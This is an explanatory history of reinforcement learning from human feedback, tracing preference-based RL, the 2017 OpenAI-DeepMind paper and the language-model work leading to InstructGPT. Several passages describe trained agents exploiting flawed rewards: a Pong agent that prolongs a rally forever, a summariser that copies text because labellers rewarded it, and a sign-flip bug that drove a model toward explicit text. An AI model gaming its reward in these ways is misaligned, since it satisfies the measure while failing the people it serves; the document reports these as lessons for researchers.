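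Of the three lines of work, preference-based reinforcement learning has the weakest claim to be the origin of RLHF. The comparisons came from the simulator, so there was no person for a model to imitate. Fürnkranz and colleagues hoped to use the human judgements in annotated chess games but left that for later. Their main contribution to the history is a formal framework that starts from preferences between trajectories and uses them to define when one policy is better than another. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every pair of trajectories can be compared by their numerical returns.

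### Short clips and a hidden policy

Judging a whole run takes time, and the expert may like one part of it and dislike another. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged this in 2011 and 2012. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, avoided the problem by asking the expert to compare two short clips that begin in the same situation. Clips lasted 10 or 20 steps in most of their tasks and 300 in the bicycle task, where 300 steps is only a few seconds of riding.

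Their method does not learn a reward function. It assumes that the expert has a particular policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like it. For any candidate policy, it computes d₁ and d₂, the average distances between each clip and what the candidate would have done from the same starting point. The probability that an expert with this policy in mind would choose the first clip is

Φ((d₂ − d₁) / σ)

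where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and σ sets how noisy the answers are. If the first clip is at distance 1 and the second at distance 2, and σ is 1, the probability is 84 percent. The method starts with a broad spread of belief over possible policies. Each answer shifts belief towards policies that would have made that answer likely, in line with Bayes' rule. In the end, the agent adopts the most probable policy it has found.

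The agent also uses these beliefs to choose its questions. In the simpler of two strategies, it draws two policies that both fit the answers so far, looks for a starting point from which they would behave differently, and shows the expert a clip of each. In the other, it asks the question it expects to change its beliefs the most. On Mountain Car, the agent learned as much from 50 questions chosen this way as from more than 500 random ones. Choosing questions carefully helped only slightly on the bicycle task and on a task with a swinging two-part robot.

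The synthetic expert had a hand-designed policy and answered using the same formula that the learner assumed, so the results show only that the inference works if people choose clips the way the formula describes.

The two groups made fair criticisms of each other. Wilson and colleagues pointed out that the experts in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* had to watch runs long enough to show how a policy spends its time. Akrour and colleagues replied in 2014 that short clips help only if they start from interesting situations, and that somebody has to know those situations in advance. The bicycle task supports Akrour and colleagues' reply. From most positions the bicycle falls over whatever the rider does, so Wilson and colleagues started their clips close to balance.

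### A field with a name

This research already had an established name when OpenAI and DeepMind published their paper in June 2017. Fürnkranz and colleagues used "preference-based reinforcement learning" in a title in 2012, and Akrour writes in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (2024) that it was the topic of his 2014 doctorate.

The field also had enough methods to need classifying. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017), by Wirth and colleagues including Akrour and Fürnkranz, distinguishes methods by what the expert compares (actions, states or trajectories) and by what the agent learns from the comparisons. Wilson and colleagues learned a policy directly. Fürnkranz and colleagues learned a model of preferences between actions, while Akrour's group learned a utility function, a score that the agent can then maximise. Most later RLHF systems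 also learn a utility function. The survey appeared in a journal some months after the 2017 paper, so it doesn't have priority, but it is evidence of how large the field had become.

### What was in print by 2012

The case for preference-based reinforcement learning rests mainly on the work of Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag. By 2012 they had published the whole loop: demonstration, comparison, fitting a score, improving a policy against that score, and repeatedly collecting new comparisons as the policy improves. This is the procedure engineers now call RLHF, apart from the language-model details. Wilson and colleagues contributed the use of short clips in the same year, and Christiano and colleagues credit both groups.

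Preference-based reinforcement learning has a stronger claim to credit than TAMER in two respects. It uses the kind of feedback that later systems mostly use. It also scores a whole course of behaviour, so the expert doesn't have to judge each action or anticipate its consequences.

Under a strict definition, the 2011 method might not count as reinforcement learning, because it tries random variations of a policy and keeps the best without working out which actions led to a good result. Researchers often count such direct searches as reinforcement learning, and Akrour and colleagues did so in the title of APRIL. Their work meets even the strict definition by 2014, when they used policy iteration and a related method called LSPI, both standard reinforcement learning algorithms, on the grid and the pole to maximise the score they had learned from comparisons.

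The loop also has precursors outside reinforcement learning. Akrour and colleagues credit Eric Brochu, Nando de Freitas and Abhijeet Ghosh with a 2007 version in which a user compares pairs of computer-generated images. The computer fits a function to the user's choices and uses it to pick the next image to show. In *Programmation*, a 2015 talk, Sebag went back further, to Herdy's 1996 work on improving the taste of coffee. If comparing, fitting and optimising were all RLHF involved, these people would have a better claim to it than anyone else in this section. The 2011 work added an agent that acts over time, which makes the search much harder because nobody can tell from a policy's settings what it will do.

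### Scripted judges and small tasks

The low numbers of comparisons come from very small problems, so they are not directly comparable to the thousands that modern systems need. Mountain Car has two variables, position and speed. The grid had 25 squares. In the pole-balancing task of 2014, the learned score had nine weights, and two judgements were enough to set them usefully. The computer had also used 33,000 random samples to build a model of how the cart moves, so it needed little help from the user to predict what a policy would do.

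The scoring functions would not have scaled easily. Akrour and colleagues write that the main limitation of their 2011 method is that the number of states grows exponentially as the robot makes finer distinctions between sensor readings. Their robot had eight infrared sensors and two motors, which gave fewer than 1,000 states. Grouping similar readings this way would probably be hopeless with the thousands of pixels in a video-game image, and a weighted sum of the share of time spent in each group could not make up for poor groups.

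Whole runs are especially hard for human judges to compare. A demonstration on the bicycle could last up to 30,000 steps, or several minutes of riding, which is a hundred times as long as the clips Wilson and colleagues used. In the 2014 experiments, the user saw only one new demonstration at a time and was supposed to compare it from memory with the best one so far. A person could manage that 15 times, but it would be a poor way to collect thousands of comparisons.

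The most serious weakness is that programs rather than people did all the judging in the 2011 and 2012 experiments. A program can only judge a task if someone has written down what counts as better, and for the maze and Mountain Car, that rule could have served as the reward. The experiments do show that an agent can recover a known goal from comparisons alone, but they don't show that a person can use the method to teach a goal that nobody knows how to write down, which was the reason for inventing it.

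Some later work came closer. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag designed the method in *On-board Robot Interactive Training* for direct interaction with a human expert and tried it in simulation and on a real e-puck, a small wheeled robot. In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Christian Daniel and colleagues had a robot learn to grasp objects. A human expert rated only some of its attempts, and a learned reward function scored the rest while the robot improved its policy. This system learned a reward model from human feedback, but the feedback was ratings rather than comparisons.

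## The case for the 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind

By 2014, researchers had published the whole loop of preference-based reinforcement learning, but their tasks were small and most of the judgments came from programs rather than people. In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues reported that people who knew nothing about the algorithm had taught agents to play Atari games from the screen image and to control simulated robots. They acknowledged that the basic approach was not theirs. Crediting them with RLHF therefore means arguing that making the approach work on problems of this size required an invention.

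### The route from AI safety

Paul Christiano had been writing since late 2014 about agents guided by human approval. *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay from about a year later, describes an agent that chooses whichever action a person would think best after reflection. A TAMER agent does much the same, except that it predicts a person's immediate key press. Christiano was thinking about future AI systems whose actions a person might need a long time to assess.

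Another of his essays, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, turns this into a procedure. A learning algorithm proposes every action, and the system usually just takes it. Occasionally the system sends a description of the action to a human operator, who scores it. The algorithm learns to propose actions that would score well if the operator reviewed them. Christiano stressed that this was "some code we could literally write today", although he didn't expect it to match the best existing systems in most domains.

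The procedure already saves human time by having a person judge only a small share of the actions. But it uses no comparisons and no separate reward model. The essay mentions neither TAMER nor preference-based reinforcement learning, and Christiano may well have reached the general idea independently.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei wrote with four other researchers, discusses the same problem of how to supervise a system when checking everything it does would take too much time. The paper calls this "scalable oversight." One suggestion was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward for only a small fraction of its decisions. The first experiments could use simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. If the agent needed few enough rewards, a person could supply them directly. The 2017 paper did something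 similar, but on much harder tasks and with comparisons instead of rewards.

Christiano later explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI systems do what people want was to train them to take actions that people rate highly. He expected this to run into serious trouble with very capable systems, partly because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well. But most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on human evaluations was impractical because people's time is expensive, and they had little interest in the deeper problems of a method they didn't expect anyone to use. Christiano wanted to get the basic version working so that people would start to work on its flaws.

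When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using synthetic feedback first, as Akrour's group and Wilson and colleagues had done. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that starting with feedback from real people would be more convincing. That decision matters for credit because, with only synthetic feedback, the paper would have had the same main weakness as the 2011 and 2012 experiments.

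Christiano's account covers only OpenAI's side of the project. Three of the paper's six authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, worked at DeepMind. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017), described the work as a step towards safe AI and named DeepMind's safety team as collaborators. Even so, when a member of the online forum LessWrong posted about the paper, Amodei, commenting as DarioAmodei, pointed out that the post's title left out DeepMind. The member replied that the title was getting long but now at least included Legg.

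### Three processes at once

The algorithm collects human comparisons, trains the reward model and trains the policy in parallel. While a person compares two clips, the agent keeps training against the latest version of the reward model.

The person compares two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls it a tie or says they can't tell. The system discards the "can't tell" answers and counts a tie as half a choice for each clip, which brings their predicted total rewards closer.

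The reward model is a neural network that gives a reward for each step. For Atari games it takes the last four images of the screen, each 84 by 84 pixels, so nobody has to decide in advance which features of the game matter. The Bradley-Terry formula then compares the total rewards for the two clips. Every step counts equally, on the assumption that people don't care whether something good happens at the start or the end of a two-second clip.

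The agent discounted later rewards only slightly. In the Atari games the discount factor γ was 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away, or nearly seven seconds of play, still counted for 37 percent of its value. A person could therefore judge two seconds of play at a time while the agent learned to plan much further ahead. The original TAMER relied on the person to consider an action's later effects when giving feedback.

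Christiano and colleagues made one change to the formula itself. They assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, which gives

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (Bradley-Terry probability) + 0.05

Suppose the reward model scores clip A ten points above clip B, but the person picks B, perhaps by pressing the wrong key. The plain formula gives that choice a probability of about 0.00005 and a penalty of 10. With the change, the probability is just over 0.05 and the penalty is about 3, so one mistake distorts the reward model less. Akrour and colleagues had assumed the opposite in 2014, when their simulated user never made a mistake if the difference between two attempts was large enough.

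In practice the system trains three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and the agent's reward is the average of their rescaled outputs. To choose which comparisons to request, the system draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and shows the person the ones on which the models' predictions differ most. If the models put the chance that clip A is better at 90, 50 and 10 percent, the system will probably show that pair. If all three estimates are 70 percent, it probably won't, even though the answer is still uncertain. Akrour and Wilson had both used more principled ways to choose comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues call their method "a crude approximation".

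### Learning from a reward that changes

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward, but here the reward changes whenever the reward model is updated. As the agent improves, it also reaches situations unlike any that people have compared, where the reward model's scores may be little better than guesses.

Because the reward model kept changing during training, Christiano and colleagues used policy gradient methods, which directly make well-rewarded actions more likely and had worked with changing rewards in earlier research. They gave the simulated robots an extra incentive to explore, since a robot that settles into a habit too early may miss what the reward model learns later. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to keep their spread constant, because comparisons don't determine the rewards' scale.

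The timing of the questions mattered too. For Atari, people compared 500 pairs of clips from an agent acting at random, and the reward model trained on these comparisons before the agent began to learn, because an untrained reward model might have taught the agent bad behaviour that it could never unlearn. The questions then gradually became less frequent, falling to about half the initial rate after 5 million frames of training and about a tenth after 45 million. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that recent behaviour carried enough weight.

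### Robots and Atari games

The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its progress. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screens. In some robot tasks, an attempt normally ends when the robot falls over, and the researchers removed those endings because the agent could have learned from them that falling was bad.

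Most of the judges were contractors. They got a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. An average comparison took them three to five seconds.

| Task | Human comparisons | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Contractors for six, an author for two | Close to learning from the true reward |
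| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors | Substantial learning on most games, failure on Qbert |
| Simulated one-legged robot does backflips | 900 | Authors | Consistent backflips with upright landings |
| Simulated two-legged robot runs on one leg | 800 | Authors | Moves forward on one leg |
| Car keeps level with traffic in Enduro | About 1,300 | Authors | Stays level for much of the time |

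For comparison, the researchers trained other agents on synthetic answers, which always favoured the clip with more true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers were between half as useful as synthetic ones and equally useful, except with Ant, a four-legged robot that learned significantly better from people. The researchers had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which turned out to help.

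With 1,400 synthetic answers, the robots did slightly better than robots that learned from the true reward. This is odd, because the synthetic answers contained no information that the true reward lacked. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model learns to reward whatever usually comes before success, so the agent gets useful feedback before it succeeds. An anonymous reviewer for NIPS (2017), which published the paper, found this explanation unsatisfying and wanted a more rigorous analysis. The conference version adds that the scale of the rewards or the incentive to explore may also have contributed.

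The Atari games were harder. With synthetic answers, the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and eventually on Seaquest and Qbert. They improved a lot on SpaceInvaders and Breakout but never caught up. Human answers were usually about as good as synthetic ones or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent that learned from people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

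In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human feedback outperformed the same type of algorithm trained on the game's own reward. An agent that drives at random almost never overtakes another car, so it rarely gets any points to learn from, but the contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking. This fits well with what another NIPS reviewer suspected, that people generally judge something like how promising a situation looks, as well as what has already gone right.

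These results need some caution because each result for human feedback on the standard tasks comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages over three or five. The contractors also worked from written criteria. Those for the one-legged robot were nearly a reward function in words, since contractors had to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right and use height as the tiebreaker. The experiments show that a large neural network can learn from real people's answers, but they don't show that people can teach a goal that nobody could have written down.

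### The backflip

The backflip is better evidence for that. Nobody had a reward function for it, and Christiano and colleagues say it was unclear how to write one. They compared 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, and the robot could then do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. In the altered version of Enduro, the agent had to keep alongside other cars rather than pass them. It did this for a substantial part of each game but had trouble when the background changed.

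The authors themselves gave the feedback for new behaviours such as the backflip, and without a true reward they could only judge success by watching. This is probably not a serious problem, because a backflip is easy to recognise. But the contractors taught only known tasks, so the paper never showed an outsider teaching an agent a new behaviour.

### How much feedback it took

An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps at 15 steps a second, or about 926 hours of play. The contractors saw 11,000 clips of 1.7 seconds each, just over five hours in total, so they judged a little more than half a percent of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues put the figure at less than 1 percent in the paper and about 0.1 percent in the abstract on the conference website.

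According to a footnote, training an agent on one game took about a day and $25 of computing. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of human labor, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Because labor now cost about as much as computing, Christiano and colleagues saw little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons much further.

### What happened when they removed parts

The researchers also tested versions of the algorithm with one part missing or changed, using synthetic answers throughout. One version collected all its comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the same rally going forever. The early comparisons had captured only part of the goal. More comparisons later in training could have corrected the reward model, which was not true of the points in CoastRunners.

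The robots also performed much worse when single frames replaced clips, and would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same level. Longer clips were more useful than shorter ones, but less useful per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose about the shortest length at which this initial time no longer made up most of the time spent on a comparison.

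Christiano and colleagues also tried replacing comparisons with exact numerical scores for each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that exact scores were hard to predict. On Atari, neither was consistently better. Since the scores came from a program, this experiment can't show whether people are better at comparing than at scoring. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because they had the impression that people compare more consistently than they score, but they give no figures for this.

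The method for choosing which pairs of clips to ask about did not reliably help. On some tasks, the agent learned better when the system picked pairs at random. This makes the overall result more convincing, because the approach evidently doesn't depend on choosing the questions carefully.

### What the paper says it owes

In the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues openly credit their predecessors, above all Akrour, whose work from 2012 and 2014 they say took "the same basic approach". They add that their own tasks had either far more degrees of freedom than Akrour's or no hand-chosen features, which required neural networks and different learning algorithms.

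Unlike the judges in the 2017 paper, Akrour's had to compare whole runs. The longer version of the 2017 paper says that its experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's but less than ten times as much human time. Each comparison therefore took much less human time, though the total went up. The shorter conference version mentions only the reduction per comparison. The calculation is partly hypothetical, because Akrour's judges were mostly programs, which spent no human time.

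The paper credits its way of asking questions to Wilson and colleagues, whose clips began in the same situation and were therefore easy to compare. Researchers can't freely choose where an Atari agent starts, so one clip might begin with the agent winning and the other with it in trouble. The researchers told contractors to ignore how the agent had got into that situation and judge only what happened in the clip.

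The conference version of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" discusses TAMER more briefly. It says that TAMER learned from ratings, required a person to watch the agent as it behaved, and was used on tasks that an agent could learn much faster. The longer version says that COACH agents learn only while a person is giving feedback, which is impractical if the agent needs thousands of hours of practice.

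"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites TAMER papers including the 2013 one that introduced VI-TAMER, which already ran reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to people's key presses. None of the differences it lists from TAMER concerns that structure. The longer version's references omit the 2008 TAMER paper, Cobot, and the work of Thomaz and Breazeal. The omission is fairly small, since the 2009 TAMER paper is included, but a reader who relied on the 2017 paper alone would get an incomplete history of agents that learn from human reward.

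### The argument that scaling was an invention

Scaling up the earlier methods required more than a bigger computer, because neither Akrour's lists of sensor states nor VI-TAMER's cell-by-cell updates could have handled a screen full of pixels. The 2017 paper replaced those parts and showed that the resulting method still learned what people wanted.

The 2017 paper also solved the problem of how much human time training takes. Earlier work could mostly ignore this problem because its tasks were small enough for a person to supervise the agent until it had learned them. Christiano and colleagues estimate that their reward model reduced the amount of human interaction by a factor of about 1,000. Measured in hours, the reduction on Atari was closer to a factor of 200. Either reduction was enough to make an otherwise impractical method usable by a small research team.

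Nobody could be sure beforehand that the method would work. A deep network can fit a few hundred comparisons and still get the goal wrong in many more ways than a weighted sum can, and a powerful learning algorithm is good at finding such errors, as the endless rally in Pong shows. If most researchers did think that training on human evaluations was impractical, the 2017 experiments changed their minds about something important. The evidence for this is Christiano's recollection of his conversations, more than five years later, so it deserves only moderate weight. But the earlier record is consistent with it, since no one had yet published a deep reinforcement learning agent that learned a range of hard tasks from human preferences.

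The backflip shows that the 2017 paper contributed more than scale. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had wanted to teach robots behaviour that a designer could recognise but not specify, and Daniel and colleagues had come close using ratings. The 2017 paper did it for a complicated movement, using comparisons.

### The argument that it was engineering

Two of the three NIPS reviewers doubted that this was a significant advance. One called the method a trivial extension of earlier work and said it involved no major difficulties. The other found the contributions "rather incremental" and would be less enthusiastic if the main advance was just using a neural network on harder tasks. The third wanted the paper accepted and correctly predicted that it would get a lot of attention.

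The sceptical reviewers had a good case. Bradley and Terry's formula was 65 years old, and the reinforcement learning algorithms came from other people's recent papers. The Atari games were the same seven that DeepMind researchers had used in 2013 to show that deep reinforcement learning worked. The parts whose removal hurt performance most were also old. Akrour's group had already kept collecting comparisons as the policy improved, and Wilson and colleagues had used short clips. The method of choosing questions was more original, though it resembled one from Daniel and colleagues, but it sometimes made performance worse.

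Amodei's comments on LessWrong also support the objection, although he meant them as reassurance. A reader had complained about the paper's long list of numerical settings and asked how many of them anyone could derive from first principles. Amodei replied that the team had deliberately taken a typical reinforcement learning system and added human feedback while changing as little else as possible. The main exceptions were the extra incentive to explore and some settings for the reward model. This is good news for safety, because it suggests that developers can add human feedback to whatever system already works, but it makes the work harder to present as a great feat of invention.

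The reviewer who saw no major difficulties probably underestimated how hard the work was. Methods often look easy once someone has written down which settings work, and the paper describes several ways this one could fail. But a method can be hard to get working without being a new idea, and most of what the team added is what people usually call good engineering.

Some people would also give the 2017 paper less credit because someone else would soon have done the same thing. Deep TAMER came out about three months later. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano himself thought someone else would probably have developed RLHF, although he was mainly discussing its use in language models. A commenter objected that no other laboratory focused on building more capable models had set it up by then, apart from Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. This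 dispute matters more for judging how much the 2017 team changed the course of AI than for deciding who was first, since most inventions would have had another inventor a little later.

The 2017 paper has a very strong claim to credit for scale, and no earlier work seriously rivals it. This is also the credit its authors claimed, writing that they had provided "the first evidence" that such techniques could scale economically to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning. The paper has no good claim to the basic idea or its first formal statement, which it credits to others.

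Credit for the first working system depends on how RLHF is defined. Christiano and colleagues built the first system that clearly qualifies if the definition requires comparisons by real people, a neural reward model and deep reinforcement learning. Under a looser definition, which requires only a reward model fitted to real people's judgements and an agent that maximises the modelled reward over time, VI-TAMER qualified four years earlier, in a 30-cell maze.

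## The case for the language-model work that led to InstructGPT

Christiano wanted to try the 2017 method on language models almost immediately. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which he posted in January 2023, he recalled building a prototype in mid-2017 with help from Alec Radford. It used an older type of neural network for text and didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then, and in 2018 he started a larger team to work on applying the method to language models, which finished its first project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe eventually led the effort to deploy it, which produced InstructGPT.

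People who think of RLHF as the way to train a chatbot have good reason to date it from these years. The method developed then differs from the 2017 one in where the policy starts, what people judge and what training maximises.

### Starting from a model that can already write

The 2017 Atari agents began by acting at random, which worked because random play often produces behavior worth preferring. A language model that chose its words at random, though, would almost never write a sentence. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had models continue a passage from a book for 24 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations, and hardly any make sense.

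They therefore started from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model that had already learned to predict the next token in text from the web. It could already write fluently, so the feedback only had to teach it what to write. Judging text also takes some understanding of language, so the reward model was another copy of GPT-2, with a new final layer that gave a single score.

Labellers, the people hired to give the feedback, judged whole responses instead of clips. They chose the best of four responses to the same prompt, which made better use of the time they spent reading the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula extends easily to four scores a, b, c and d:

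P(first response chosen) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c) + exp(d))

A response that scores one point more than three equal rivals has a 48 percent chance of winning.

Ouyang and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action, which makes training a bandit problem, whereas Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, treat each token as an action. Without discounting, the difference hardly matters, because every token receives the whole response's score.

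### What the KL penalty does

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the KL penalty, using a stand-in reward for cheerful writing. One sample included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

To prevent this, they trained the model to maximise an adjusted reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The probability that the model in training writes this response is π(y | x), and the probability that the starting model would have written it is ρ(y | x). The logarithm is natural, and its average over the responses the model in training writes is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which gives the KL penalty its name.

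Suppose the starting model would give a certain response once in 1,000 tries and the model in training gives it once in 10. The ratio is 100, and its logarithm is 4.6. Ziegler and colleagues set β at 0.1 for summaries of news articles, which makes the penalty 0.46. They had rescaled the reward model so that its scores for the starting model's own text had a standard deviation of 1, so the response would have to score nearly half a standard deviation higher to offset the penalty. For summaries of Reddit posts they set β at 0.03, and the penalty for the same change would have been only 0.14.

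The best possible policy under this reward has a simple form. It gives each response a probability proportional to

ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B. The starting model writes A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, and B scores one point higher. If β is 1, the best policy writes B 23 percent of the time. If β is 0.5, it writes B 45 percent of the time, and if β is 0.1, more than 99.9 percent. A policy trained this way is therefore a compromise between what people prefer and what the starting model would have written. The 2017 work didn't need this compromise because its agents started from random play, and there was no reason to keep them close to it.

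The penalty also keeps the model's writing varied, and in some tasks it reduced what labellers had to judge. For continuations of book passages, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

An accident showed how well the penalty preserved fluency. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever text labellers liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

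### Where the KL penalty came from

Ziegler and colleagues credit the penalty to two papers led by Natasha Jaques. The earlier one, *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), is about generating melodies. A neural network can learn to predict the next note from existing music, but its own melodies tend to wander and get stuck on repeated notes. Jaques and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the network for following rules of music theory, and penalised it for moving away from a frozen copy of itself. People rated the new melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original network's.

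The new network maximised

expected reward / c − KL divergence from the original network

where c is a constant. Multiplying the whole expression by c doesn't change which policy is best, and it gives the expected reward minus c times the divergence. This is the objective Ziegler and colleagues used, with c in place of β.

The reasons were similar. Jaques and colleagues wrote that hand-written rewards often can't be fully trusted, so a network should keep most of what it learned from data and use the reward to correct particular faults. A reward model fitted to a few thousand human choices needs at least as much caution. But *Sequence Tutor* took its music rewards from written rules, so it is a source for one part of RLHF rather than an early example of it.

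The idea of maximising reward while staying close to an earlier policy is older still. Jaques and colleagues took it from KL control, a branch of control theory, and cite work from 2007 and 2012. They say they were the first to use KL control to improve a pre-trained neural network that generates sequences.

Their later paper, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), came much closer to RLHF. They trained chatbots on a fixed collection of conversations with people. They worked out several reward functions from the conversations afterwards, trained a system on each and then had the systems talk to people live. They released the paper in July 2019, two months before Ziegler and colleagues released theirs, so Ziegler's team was not the first to train a system that produces language by reinforcement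 learning on people's reactions. The main difference is that Jaques and colleagues inferred what people liked from how they behaved in conversation, while the OpenAI labellers chose between responses.

### The summariser that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues tried their method on two kinds of task. In the style tasks, labellers picked the continuation of a book passage that was most positive and happy, or most vividly descriptive. After training on only 5,000 choices, the model produced text that labellers preferred to the starting model's 88 percent of the time for happy text and 86 percent for vivid description. The researchers also trained a model to write happy text using scores from a program that recognises positive product reviews, but labellers preferred the model trained on human choices 77 percent of the time.

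Summarization was harder. The researchers collected 60,000 choices from labellers for each of two datasets: news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and posts from Reddit. They kept collecting choices while the policy trained, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017. The table shows how often labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to the alternatives.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
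|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no further training | 96% | 91% |
| Model trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model's summaries beat those of human writers 96 percent of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the source text, which was suspicious. The model had become what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier". In its summaries of news articles, 98 percent of the sentences were copied whole from the article, compared with 71 percent for Reddit posts. It copied selectively, usually skipping openings such as "hi" or "hey".

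The one real advantage of copying was accuracy. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves, those from the model that copied were accurate for 29 of the news articles and 26 of the Reddit posts. Those from the model trained on human-written summaries were accurate for only 19 and 8, because it often paraphrased badly or swapped people's names. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying. The researchers also suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

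The method worked in that the model learned what labellers rewarded, but the labellers were not rewarding what the researchers wanted. The researchers agreed with each other on the best of four responses about 60 percent of the time, but with the labellers only about 40 percent of the time. Choosing at random would give 25 percent agreement. The researchers blamed the quality of the labels, and especially the difficulty of checking labellers' work during training.

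Ziegler and colleagues had also tried asking for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently, and their scores drifted during training as they got used to the changing model's text. MacGlashan and colleagues had found a similar effect with their virtual dog, whose trainers judged it against its earlier behaviour. These findings are better evidence for using comparisons than the impressions reported in 2017, although Ziegler and colleagues give no figures for the drift.

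### Summaries people preferred to their own

Stiennon and colleagues set out to improve the quality of the labels. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. They also switched from collecting choices during training to sending labellers large batches of summaries, and after each batch they retrained the models on everything collected so far. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time on which of two summaries was better. Researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, so the remaining disagreement was probably mostly about hard cases.

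The models were larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and they first learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Reinforcement learning now started from these fine-tuned models, and the KL penalty was measured against them. The researchers then fitted a reward model to comparisons between pairs of summaries, and they released 64,832 of these comparisons.

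In 61 percent of cases, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those the Reddit users had written. For a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43 percent. Training on comparisons evidently improved quality more than a tenfold increase in size did.

Some of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries, which usually cover more. Adjusting for length lowered the preference for the trained models' summaries over the Reddit users' by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65 percent of the time. Labellers also rated 45 percent of this model's summaries 7 out of 7, compared with 23 percent of the Reddit users' summaries.

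The models also summarised news articles nearly as well as people did, despite not having trained on any. This suggests that the labellers had taught them something about summarising in general. Training on the reward model gave better summaries than training on ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, which compares a summary's wording with that of a human-written one.

### From summaries to instructions

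In earlier experiments, researchers had trained each model for one task. InstructGPT had to do whatever users asked, such as writing a story, answering a question or rewriting a paragraph. Most of the prompts came from people trying out earlier versions of the models on OpenAI's website. Labellers wrote the first prompts, because users of GPT-3, the model InstructGPT started from, rarely phrased their requests as instructions.

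Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test. The first stage of training used about 13,000 prompts with written answers, and the reward model used 33,000 prompts with rankings. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so labellers produced a lot of data from each prompt they read. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts, for which the reward model provided all the scores.

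Training on human preferences made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". They reduced it by adding a third term to the objective:

score − β × log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) + λ × log-probability of ordinary text

The last term rewards the model for continuing to predict the kind of text it originally learned from, and λ sets the term's weight. Adding this term worked better than increasing β, which lowered the scores the reward model gave without fully restoring performance.

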